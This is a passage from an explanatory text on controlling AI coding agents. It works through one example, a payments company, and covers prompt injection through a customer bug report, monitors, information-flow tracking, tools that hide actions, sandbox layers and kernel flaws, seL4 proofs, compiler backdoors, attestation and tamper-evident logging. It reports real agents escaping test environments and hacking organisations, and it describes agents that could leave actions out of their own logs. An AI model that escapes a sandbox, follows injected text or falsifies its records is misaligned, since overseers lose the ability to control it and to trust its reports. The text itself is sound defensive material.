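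Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference to a file that also carries the permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have given one to the compiler.

The payments company can partly apply this by giving the agent only the permissions each task needs. An agent fixing a web page would then be unable to change refund approvals, whatever it read. But the compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, whereas a language model gets instructions and data in a single stream, which makes it harder to tell whose request the agent is carrying out. If the task is to repair the refund code, the agent needs permission to edit that code, and the customer's sentence could still influence the edit.

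A monitor that reads the bug report can be influenced in the same way. Hiding tool outputs from the monitor, as Anthropic does in auto mode, reduces this risk but also keeps the monitor from noticing when an output is wrong.

### Tracking where data came from

With *information-flow tracking*, ordinary software labels each piece of data by its source and keeps the label attached as the agent uses the data. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The software checks the labels before allowing a tool call, so it doesn't need to recognise hostile text.

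*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system with two main rules. One allows a consequential action only if untrusted data hasn't influenced the decision to take it. The other allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it, and blocks messages that contain untrusted links. For some tools, FIDES requires an action to satisfy both rules. Requiring only one, as it does for other tools, permits more useful work but gives less protection.

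At the payments company, the bug report would get an untrusted label. Once the agent reads it, everything the agent decides is untrusted too, so the first rule stops the agent from submitting a change. The customer's sentence can no longer cause harm, but the agent can't fix the bug either.

The company could have an engineer approve these changes. If 150 of the 400 weekly changes start from customers' reports, and the monitor still flags 5% of the rest, the engineer would have to read about 160 changes a week instead of 20. The engineer could instead rewrite each report as a trusted task before the agent sees it, but that also takes time, and the engineer might copy the hostile sentence into the task.

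Some designs reduce this loss of usefulness by storing untrusted text in a variable, which the model that plans the work can pass to a tool without reading. In CaMeL, one such design, the plan can't depend on what tools return during the task. That would suit an agent that sends the same refund report to the finance team every week, but not one that has to find out why refunds are a cent too high, since each step depends on what the last one revealed. FIDES lets the agent read a variable, but the agent then can't take some later actions. The loss of usefulness is therefore greatest for investigation and repair, which is most of what the payments agent does.

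A label also doesn't show whether data is true. The false "All tests passed" message came from the company's own test runner, so it would carry a trusted label and satisfy every rule.

### Tools that do more than they say

Agents choose tools by reading their descriptions, which may not match the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 2,214 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In 775 of them (35%), at least one tool had a description that misrepresented its code. Across all servers, 11.3% of tools had no description. The most common mismatch was a description that covered more than the code did, so the 35% is not the share of servers with hidden actions. A testing tool that is described as running every test but runs only some would mislead the company in much the same way as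 the runner that found no tests.

Hidden actions are harder to notice because the returned text may be entirely true. Suppose `run_tests` runs all 212 tests correctly but also sends error reports containing customers' details to the company that made the tool. The agent, the monitor and the reviewer see an ordinary request and a correct result. Information-flow tracking doesn't help unless somebody has labelled the tool as one that sends data out.

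The payments company could read the tool's code before installing it and again after each update. It could also use separate software to record which files the tool changes and which addresses it contacts, then compare that record with the tool's description. If the sandbox blocks all outside addresses, the tool can't send out the error reports, even if nobody knows it tries to.

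## The sandbox and the software beneath it

A sandbox can stop `run_tests` from sending out customers' details even if nobody knows that it tries to. But the sandbox is software too. It depends on an operating system, the compiler that translated that system, and a processor that another company designed, and a fault in any of these could undo the restriction.

### The layers of a sandbox

Most sandbox restrictions depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system. Only the kernel has full access to the hardware, so other programs must go through it to open a file, reserve memory or send data. An engineer restricts an agent by configuring the kernel to block specific operations.

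Suppose the payments company's agent works in a container inside a virtual machine. It is allowed to contact only a few addresses, and it has a key for submitting changes.

| Layer | What it limits | What it needs from the layers beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The files a program can open and the requests it can make | The kernel checks every request correctly |
| Container | How much of the machine a group of programs can see | The kernel, which all containers on the machine share, keeps them apart |
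| Virtual machine | Everything inside it, including its own separate kernel | The hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the processor keep each one to its own memory |
| Network rules | The addresses the agent can contact | The agent can't control whatever enforces the rules |
| Credentials | What other services will do for the agent | Those services check the key, and no stronger key is within reach |

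The process limits and the container depend on the same kernel, so using both adds little protection against a flaw in it. A program that gains control of the kernel can ignore the limits, leave the container, and switch off any network rules the kernel enforces. It remains inside the virtual machine, though, and a separate firewall would still restrict the addresses it can contact.

Credentials can limit the damage even after the other layers fail, because the services that check them run elsewhere. A key that only allows submitting changes can't be used to approve them. But if an administrator has left a more powerful key on the server, a program that escapes the virtual machine may be able to use it.

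Network rules limit which machines the agent can contact, not what those machines do next. If the agent can download software from a package server, the company has to trust that server not to forward the agent's traffic elsewhere.

### Flaws and wrong settings

An agent may get past a sandbox because the barrier has a flaw or because somebody set it up wrongly. The kernel has a flaw if it is configured to keep the agent away from the customer database and fails to do so. But if an engineer shares the server's whole disk with the container instead of just the project folder, the agent can reach the database even though the kernel is working correctly.

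The two problems are equally bad for customers, but the company has to look for them differently. A flaw in a widely used kernel affects everyone who runs it, so many people may be looking for it, and its developers can fix it for all of them. The shared disk is a problem only at the payments company, and no update will correct it, because even a flawless kernel would enforce the mistake. A mathematical proof has the same limit. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021) announces a proof that a kernel protects secrets "when it is correctly configured to do so".

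In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports four such organisations in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The testers had assumed the agents were isolated, but they needed to check this.

The payments company can check its settings by running a small, harmless program in the agent's place. The program tries to open a planted file outside the project folder, contact an outside server that the company owns, and approve a change with the agent's key. All three attempts should fail. The program should also try a few things the agent is allowed to do, because a broken network connection would also keep it from reaching the server, and the company could mistake that for a working sandbox.

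The company should repeat the check whenever somebody changes the settings. But the check is much less likely to find flaws, because they may appear only after an unusual series of requests that a simple test wouldn't make.

### Flaws in a large kernel

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) reports that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, 20 million lines would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. An attacker needs only one that helps them escape from a container, though most of the bugs wouldn't.

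In March 2026, Heiser wrote that about ten critical exploits were listed for Linux each year. In November, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had found 948 Linux flaws that could give a program full control of a machine, for about $1.2 million. The two counts use different criteria, but the gap suggests that the public list was short partly because people had not searched as hard.

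OpenAI's model also patched the flaws, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). A patch protects the payments company only after the company installs it, and Linux's developers usually have to accept it first. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a separate search at Microsoft that led to 59 reports, 38 of which had produced accepted fixes by the time of writing.

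Some of the flaws are in code meant to prevent harm. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, and a component called the eBPF verifier is supposed to reject unsafe ones. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes how the company's models searched for errors that don't make a program crash. They found more than a hundred correctness violations in the verifier, one of which had been there since 2020, according to Antipov's *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (2026).

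If models can find kernel flaws this cheaply, a company that runs a very capable agent in a container on a shared kernel should assume the agent could find flaws in that kernel. A virtual machine helps because the agent would then also have to find a flaw in the hypervisor or the processor. A more ambitious remedy is to use a kernel small enough for people to prove correct.

### A kernel with a proof

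The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, meaning it does only the work that needs full access to the hardware. It keeps programs in separate areas of memory, passes messages between them and shares out processor time. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly (instructions written directly for the processor), so it was small enough to meet Anderson's third requirement unusually strictly. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the C code always does what its specification describes. The program Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proof.

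They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel should achieve, an intermediate version adds the data structures, and the C code is what programmers compile. The proof shows that each more detailed version *refines* the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the version above doesn't allow. Suppose the C code is in state s, the specification is in state σ, and a relation R holds between them because they describe the same situation. The proof has to show that

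if R(σ, s) and the code can move from s to s′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′)

So if R holds at the start, it holds after every step. For example, if the specification prohibits a program from accessing another program's memory, the C code prevents that access after any series of requests.

The proof's most useful feature for an overseer is that it assumes almost nothing about the programs the kernel confines. Klein and colleagues let those programs change anything within their reach in any way, so the result covers programs that are "benign, buggy, or malicious". A sandbox that has held against today's agents may fail against a cleverer one next year, but the proof already covers every request that a cleverer agent could make.

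The proof also uncovered errors that ordinary use had missed, even though the kernel was very small. Student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had revealed 16 defects before the team began checking the C code in earnest, and verification revealed another 144.

Proofs like this have taken a lot of work. It took about 2.2 person-years to design and write seL4 and 11 to prove it correct, plus another 9 for tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The same kind of proof would have been impractical for a system as large as Linux. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work.

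AI is reducing the effort that formal verification takes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. People still have to decide which properties are worth proving.

A specification can also be wrong. Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's objection that their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the code and uses simpler concepts, so people can check it more easily. Later work proved that seL4 can protect programs' data from unauthorised changes and keep it secret. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the verification work, completed the last of these security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors.

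Keeping the kernel small doesn't remove the need to trust the code outside it. In seL4, a program outside the kernel decides how to divide up memory, so the proof doesn't have to show that those decisions make sense. But Klein and colleagues point out that this program is still part of the trusted computing base.

The payments agent needs ordinary Linux tools, which seL4 doesn't provide. The company could run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, and run the gate and the log as separate programs outside that virtual machine. An agent that took over Linux would then control only its own virtual machine. It could still submit a change that rounds refunds wrongly, because it needs a channel to the gate to do its job.

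### What the proof takes for granted

The table compares what Klein and colleagues assumed in 2009 with the current list in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Part | In 2009 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Assumed correct | Tools check its output on some types of processor |
| Assembly code | Assumed correct | Assumed correct, after review by hand |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | Left out of the proof | Left out of the proof |
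| Management of the processor's caches | Assumed correct | Assumed correct |
| Hardware | Assumed correct | Assumed correct |

The boot code loads the kernel and puts it into its starting state. The proof shows that every later step is safe if that starting state is correct, so an error in the boot code could mean the proof doesn't apply. Caches are small, fast stores that hold copies of data from memory. If the kernel manages them badly, a program may read an old copy after the original has changed.

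The proof also currently assumes that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly, because a faulty network card of this kind could overwrite the kernel. The proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing leaks, where one program learns something about another from how long an operation takes. Sison (2026) describes work on proving protection against these leaks, but the protection depends on the hardware providing suitable operations.

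Faults have been found in code that the proofs assume is correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault in cache management that allowed a program with certain permissions to crash the kernel. It affected every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors, including the verified ones, unless the kernel ran in a special mode for hosting virtual machines. Another fault, in the code that switches between programs, let one program overwrite a value belonging to another. Neither fault invalidated the proofs, because they had assumed that both pieces of code were correct.

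The crash would stop the payments agent along with everything else, so it is at least fail-secure. The same release fixed a worse flaw that could let an attacker run code with the kernel's full privileges. That flaw affected only an unverified version that runs virtual machines on x86-64 processors, which most company servers use. Heiser adds that the proofs cover only systems that use a single processor core, and most servers have many. The payments company therefore couldn't install seL4 on an ordinary server and expect the proofs to apply.

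The list of assumptions is still valuable because it shows where to look for problems. The seL4 Foundation advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions first. Its developers later audited the code that the proofs don't cover and fixed several security problems, some of which Anthropic had reported, according to the foundation's *seL4 News*. Auditing about 1,200 lines of boot code and a few hundred lines of assembly is manageable, but nobody could make a similarly short list of assumptions for Linux.

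### Taking the compiler off the list

The 2009 proof covered C code, but processors run the binary instructions that a compiler produces from it, and compilers have bugs. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* cites a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. More recently, Anthropic's models found several dozen ways in which the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, broke the language's safety rules.

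Sewell and colleagues tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, but found the result unsatisfactory. The C standard is ambiguous in places, and kernel programmers sometimes break it on purpose, so the two proofs might rely on different interpretations of the same line of C. The compiled kernel could then be wrong even if both proofs were correct.

They instead used GCC, an ordinary compiler, and checked the binary it produced. One tool used a detailed mathematical model of the Arm processor to work out what the binary's 11,736 instructions do. Other tools translated this description and the meaning of the C code into a common, simple language. Automatic provers then tried to show, function by function, that the binary did only what the C code allowed.

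This worked for every function the original proof covered, as long as GCC used a modest level of optimisation, which made the kernel 15% to 20% slower. Other researchers later built similar tools for 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*.

The company that uses seL4 now has to trust the checking tools instead of the compiler. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that two of these tools provide less assurance than Isabelle/HOL. Relying on the tools is still an improvement, because a bad binary gets through only if the compiler makes an error and the tools fail to catch it. If a tool wrongly rejects a good binary, the developers lose some time but security is unaffected.

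### Thompson's argument

A compiler might also be malicious. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argues that reading a program's source code cannot show that the program is safe if the compiler is malicious.

He began with a harmless example. C programmers write `\v` for a character called a vertical tab, which a computer stores as the number 11. The C compiler is itself written in C. The first time somebody adds `\v` to the compiler's source, they have to write the number 11, because the existing compiler has no rule for `\v`. Once they have built a new compiler from that source, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. From then on, the number is nowhere in the source, but every new compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

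Thompson showed that a back door can survive in the same way. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that, when it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a new version of itself. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both changes from the source. The source of both the compiler and the password program is now clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one still adds the back door.

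An engineer at the payments company could read all of the gate's source code in an afternoon, but the source wouldn't reveal a back door added by the compiler. A compromised compiler could build a gate that also lets through any change containing a certain comment. If the gate is written in Python, the risk is in the interpreter that runs it instead. Thompson said he could equally have put the back door in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and that it would be harder to detect at lower levels.

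He concluded that people can't trust code they "did not totally create" themselves. Taken literally, this rules out almost all computing, since few companies both write their own compiler and design their own processor. He showed that such a back door is possible, not that any particular compiler has one. He also assumed that people check only the source code. Sewell and colleagues avoid the problem for seL4 by checking the binary, so it doesn't matter whether an error introduced by GCC is accidental or deliberate.

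### A second compiler and reproducible builds

Few programs have a proof like seL4's, but anyone with a second compiler can test a suspect one. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s and the second compiler B. Write A(s) for the program that A produces from s. The test has three steps:

1. Use B to compile s. This produces a new compiler, X = B(s).
2. Use X to compile s again. This produces Y = X(s).
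3. Use A to compile s, and compare A(s) with Y.

If A is clean, then A and X are both translations of the same source. B may produce slower instructions than A does, so the files for A and X may look different, but A and X should behave the same way. Given the same source, they should produce identical files. If A has Thompson's back door, A(s) will contain it too, but Y won't as long as B is clean, so the comparison will reveal a difference.

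Security researchers call this *diverse double-compiling*. B can be slow and old-fashioned, as long as it translates this one source correctly. But B must not contain the same back door as A, which it might if its developers built it with a copy of A. The files would then match despite the back door. A match also doesn't rule out a back door in the source itself, so somebody still has to read the source.

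The test works only if a compiler produces the same file every time it gets the same source. Many don't, because they write the date, a folder name or items in an unpredictable order into the file. Removing these differences makes a build *reproducible*, so people on separate machines can compile the same source and check that their files are identical.

This would help the payments company with its deployment step, which is supposed to install the same code that the monitor scored. The company could build each change on a second machine that the agent can't reach, then compare the result with the installed program. If someone had tampered with the first build machine, the files would differ. But if both machines used the same compromised compiler, they would produce the same back door and the files would match, no matter how many other people repeated the build with that compiler.

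Reproducible builds detect tampering that happens after the source code is written, but checking the compiler requires a second compiler. Both checks can raise false alarms, since a timestamp left in the build or a bug in the second compiler will make the files differ. The company needs someone who will investigate mismatches and not get into the habit of dismissing them.

### Attestation

Even if the company has a good copy of the gate, it still needs to know that the server is running that copy. This is harder when the server belongs to a cloud provider, since whoever controls the machine could run something else and report that it is running the right copy. With *attestation*, the hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded.

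The processor's maker gives each chip a secret key and publishes a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures. When the software starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it. The payments company sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint and that number. The company checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one it expected, and confirms that the number is the one it just sent, which stops a dishonest host from replaying an old statement.

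If everything matches, the company has good evidence that a genuine chip loaded this exact software, though not that the software works well.

The statement may also be out of date, even if the signature is new. If the hardware took the fingerprint when the server started on Monday and an attacker took over the running program on Wednesday, a statement signed on Friday could still show Monday's fingerprint. Bodea and colleagues explicitly don't design Omega to defend against a component that an attacker compromises after the system has validated it.

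Attestation covers only what somebody chose to include. If the gate reads its threshold from a separate file, a manager could raise it from 70 to 85 without changing the gate's fingerprint. The company could include the file, but then every legitimate change to the settings would produce a new fingerprint, and somebody would have to approve it. Omega makes this more practical by measuring in advance the parts that seldom change, so each new statement has to cover only the agents, models and other parts that do change.

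If a supplier provides both the program and its expected fingerprint, a match shows only that the company is running what the supplier sent. With a reproducible build, the company can compile the source and compute the fingerprint itself. Attestation then connects the running program to source code that people can read, provided the compiler translates the source faithfully.

The company relies less on the cloud provider's software, but it has to trust the chip maker to design the security features correctly, keep its signing keys secret and certify only genuine chips. Omega uses processors from AMD and graphics chips from Nvidia, so its users have to trust both companies. Security hardware sometimes has flaws. Antipov reports one in Caliptra, an open design for a hardware security module, that could have let someone replace firmware after the module had checked it but before the machine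 loaded it. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

The payments company would also still be trusting the cloud provider not to open the machine or spy on it indirectly. Omega is supposed to withstand a provider that controls all the ordinary software on the machine, but Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect leaks through things like timing. The provider could attempt both, because its staff have physical access to the machine and it decides which other customers' programs share it.

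How much the exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on who the attacker might be. If the payments company is worried about a remote intruder who has taken over the provider's management software, attestation helps by removing that large, complicated system from the trusted computing base. The exclusion is much more serious if a bank wants proof that the payments company isn't altering the gate on a server in the company's own office, because the company has physical access to the server.

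## Logs and other records

Attestation can show a bank which version of the gate was running. If the bank also asks what the gate let through in March, the payments company has to produce its log. Its own engineers would use the same log if refunds started coming out wrong. "We have the logs" is an incomplete answer to both the bank and the engineers because it conflates four properties, and a log can have three of them without the fourth.

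- *Completeness* means that every relevant event has an entry. The log is incomplete if an urgent fix goes live through a script that writes no entry.
- *Integrity* means that nobody has altered, deleted or reordered the entries since the software wrote them.
- *Attribution* means that each entry names whoever really acted. If the agent and two engineers share a database account, an entry can show exactly which table disappeared without showing who deleted it.
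- *Being read* means that a person or program examines the entries in time to do something about them.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), which proposes questions for judging an agent's records, finds that the usual tools for observing agents don't address attribution or integrity at all. Integrity is probably the easiest of the four to add, because cryptographers worked out how to protect it decades ago.

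### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each hash covers both an entry and the hash before it. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the first three entries, H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value, then

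h₁ = H(h₀, e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

Suppose e₁ records that the agent submitted its refund fix, e₂ records a score of 82, and e₃ records that the reviewer rejected it. If an administrator later changes the 82 to 28, the entry no longer matches h₂. The administrator can compute a new h₂, but then h₃ and every later hash are wrong.

An administrator could recompute all the hashes in seconds, even for a long log, so the chain protects the log only if the administrator can't reach some part of the scheme. Another organisation could hold a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint, or the software could mix a secret key into every hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain with a key on logs of ten entries. The chain detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries, as expected when the attacker doesn't have the key.

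Chains are slow to check, though. If the bank holds only the latest hash and wants to confirm the second entry of a million, it has to go through every later entry.

### Merkle trees

A *Merkle tree* makes this check much shorter by hashing the entries in pairs. With eight entries, the software first hashes each one to get h₁ through h₈. It then hashes h₁ with h₂, h₃ with h₄ and so on, which leaves four hashes. It hashes those in pairs to get two, then hashes the two together to get a single hash called the root.

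To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the company sends the bank the entry and three hashes:

1. The bank hashes entry 3 and combines the result with h₄, which gives the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. It combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. It combines that with the hash for entries 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If this root matches the one the bank already holds, entry 3 is in the log. To pass off a different entry as entry 3, the company would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

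Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In PunkGo, Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for 10,000 entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that proving one event belonged to a log of 80 million could take 800 MB with a hash chain, but took 3 KB with the paper's tree.

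The company can also use their tree to prove that today's log extends yesterday's. The bank supplies two roots, and the company has to send enough hashes to rebuild both from the same early entries. It can't do that if it has rewritten any of those entries.

A dishonest company could still keep two logs and show one to the bank and the other to a regulator. Each log would pass every check on its own. To catch this, the bank and the regulator have to compare roots, or the company has to publish a single root for everyone. Crosby and Wallach also stress that somebody has to ask for the proofs. If the company knows that nobody will check an entry, it can change the entry without being caught.

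### Protecting entries written before a break-in

Suppose an intruder takes over the payments company's log server on Wednesday and finds the secret key. If the server has used the same key all week, the intruder can now forge Monday's entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to prevent this, which they had first presented in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The server shares its first key, A₁, with a separate trusted machine. For each entry, it then does the following:

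1. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code, which nobody without that key can produce. The code covers the hash chain up to and including the new entry.
2. It hashes the key to get the next one, so A₂ = H(A₁), A₃ = H(A₂) and so on.
3. It permanently erases the old key.

The intruder can compute every key from Wednesday onwards, but none of the earlier ones, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The intruder therefore can't forge Monday's entries. This protection of earlier entries is called *forward security*. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can compute all the keys and check the whole log.

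The intruder can still delete Monday's entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent this, and that theirs only guarantees that the deletion will be detected once the server next contacts the trusted machine. If the two machines communicate every night, the company may not learn of the deletion for a day. If the connection is good enough, it's simpler to send every entry to the trusted machine immediately.

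Entries written after the break-in have no protection, because the intruder now controls what the server writes. In an email that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey wrote that such logs work only if the machine "is honest when the logs are written". This assumption is reasonable for a server that an outsider might one day break into, but weaker for software that runs an untrusted agent, because the agent may be able to influence what the software records from the first entry onward.

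### Events that never reach the log

These methods protect an entry only after it is written. If the agent's software fails to record a command, the chain links the entries on either side, and every hash still matches. If the software records "All tests passed" when no tests ran, the chain preserves the false entry.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if an agent can leave actions out of its log, no method that reads only the log can verify a claim about everything the agent did. Take the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent in March. In one possible history, the agent sent two emails, both approved. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only the log must give the same result in both. If that result is that the claim is true, it is wrong in the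 second history. Signing the entries doesn't help, because the signatures would be valid in both.

An experiment in *Hearsay*, which Zhao cites, is consistent with the proof. A hash chain over the record that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The test was small, but a larger one of the same kind should give the same result, because the zero wasn't due to luck.

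The proofs in VET, by Grigor and colleagues, have a similar gap. They can show that each output came from the declared agent, but VET doesn't guarantee that the host delivers every output. The operator of a trading agent could disclose its profitable decisions and hide the rest, and every disclosed decision would still have a valid proof.

Entries can also go missing without dishonesty, for example because a disk is full. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) asks whether a log stays complete under real load, and notes that under compliance guides, software should write each entry when the event happens, not reconstruct it when the task ends. The payments company has to decide whether the agent stops (fail-secure) or continues (fail-open) when the log can't accept an entry. If the agent continues, the failure is usually silent, because the missing entry would have been the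 sign that something happened.

Speed is rarely a good reason to let the agent continue. PunkGo's median time to process and record an action was under 1.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model may spend choosing the action.

### Who should write the log

To find missing entries, the company needs a second record from something the agent doesn't control. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. The systems the agent acts on are obvious candidates to keep such logs. At the payments company, these systems include the code repository, the database and the gateway for outgoing traffic.

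| | Record kept by the agent's own software | Record kept by the systems it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | The task, the reasoning, each tool call and the result the agent received | Which account made which change, and when |
| What it may omit | Anything the software drops, or that the agent does by another route | The agent's reasons, and actions on systems that keep no record |
| Who could falsify it | The team that runs the agent, or an agent that gains control of the software | The administrators of those systems |
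| Attribution | It names the agent and the task, but nothing confirms this | It names an account, which several people or agents may share |

The company needs both kinds of record. Zhang points out that an operating system's audit records are too low-level to link to an agent's actions. They might show that a program opened 40 files, but not that the agent was trying to fix a refund.

*Hearsay* (2026) describes a recorder that is harder for the agent's software to avoid. The software has to call the model to do anything, so a separate process logs every request to the model and every reply. A program then compares this log with the software's own record. Events that appear only in the separate log are omissions from that record, and events that appear only in the software's record are inventions or rewrites.

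The program matters because people or models who simply read both records may miss the differences. In the *Hearsay* experiments, examiners who received the outside log did no better than examiners who had only the software's record. Most of what they cited from the outside log was the agent's own statements, which could be false even though the log proves the agent made them.

Zhao constructs a case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires a separate server to hold an approval for each email's exact recipient and attachment. For one email, the agent's log records a click on "confirm" in the chat window, but the server holds no approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email refutes the firm's claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email with an approval and show that no email could bypass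 the email gateway.

For another email, somebody lost the server's log for that hour while moving it to new storage. The record contains no approval, but a person may still have given one, so Zhao treats the case as undecidable rather than as a violation.

In the same case, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway's record reveals the mismatch, but no one can explain it because the records don't show whether the agent or a person sent the email. The payments company could easily avoid the same problem by giving the agent its own account.

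Zhao's argument assumes that the second writer keeps an accurate record and that the team running the agent can't alter it. At a small company, one administrator may control the agent, the repository and the gateway, so all three logs depend on that person's honesty. A checkpoint held by the bank would then help more than a fourth log.

Responsibility for logging may also be divided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks an agent's developers to build logging that captures tool calls, results and reasoning, and asks the companies that deploy the agent to protect the logs from tampering. So even if the payments company protected its log perfectly, it could still depend on the developer for what the log contains.

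### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation that uses the system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

The Article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by features such as their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

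The duty doesn't apply yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026, which Zhang's paper still gives, but the EU postponed it in July 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gives two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I

Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The payments company's coding agent is probably not high-risk, since Annex III doesn't list ordinary software maintenance, but an agent that decided who could have a credit card might well be.

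According to activemind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

These rules mostly address completeness, and only in general terms. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering, and Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A provider could probably comply even if the agent's own software writes the log. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

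Even a detailed log of inputs, outputs and tool calls may leave out misunderstandings between people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check something. For example, a payments log might show that a reviewer approved a refund fix, but not that the reviewer thought a colleague had already tested it.

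### Logs that nobody reads

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the stored records of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs, which made up three incidents, had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting to look.

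The records were good enough to reveal the problem, but nobody looked at them for about three months. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic had by then reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Their systems presumably kept some records too, so a second log doesn't help unless someone reads it.

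People can't read all of these logs. A later Anthropic review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At one minute each, reading them would take a person about 4,000 years of full-time work. A model therefore has to read most of the log, and what the company finds depends on how often that model misses something. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment as they happen. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

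The longer a company keeps its logs, the later it can start reviewing them. If Anthropic had deleted its records after 60 days, the April runs would have been gone before the review began. But the payments company's logs may contain customers' details, which it shouldn't keep for longer than it needs them. Crosby and Wallach's tree partly resolves this conflict by letting a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

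### How a bad log damages other safeguards

Suppose customers report that refunds have been a cent too low since some time in March. An engineer uses the log to find which change went live just before the error began. If the log has no entry for that change, the engineer may undo a harmless one and leave the fault in place. An incorrect server clock could cause the same mistake.

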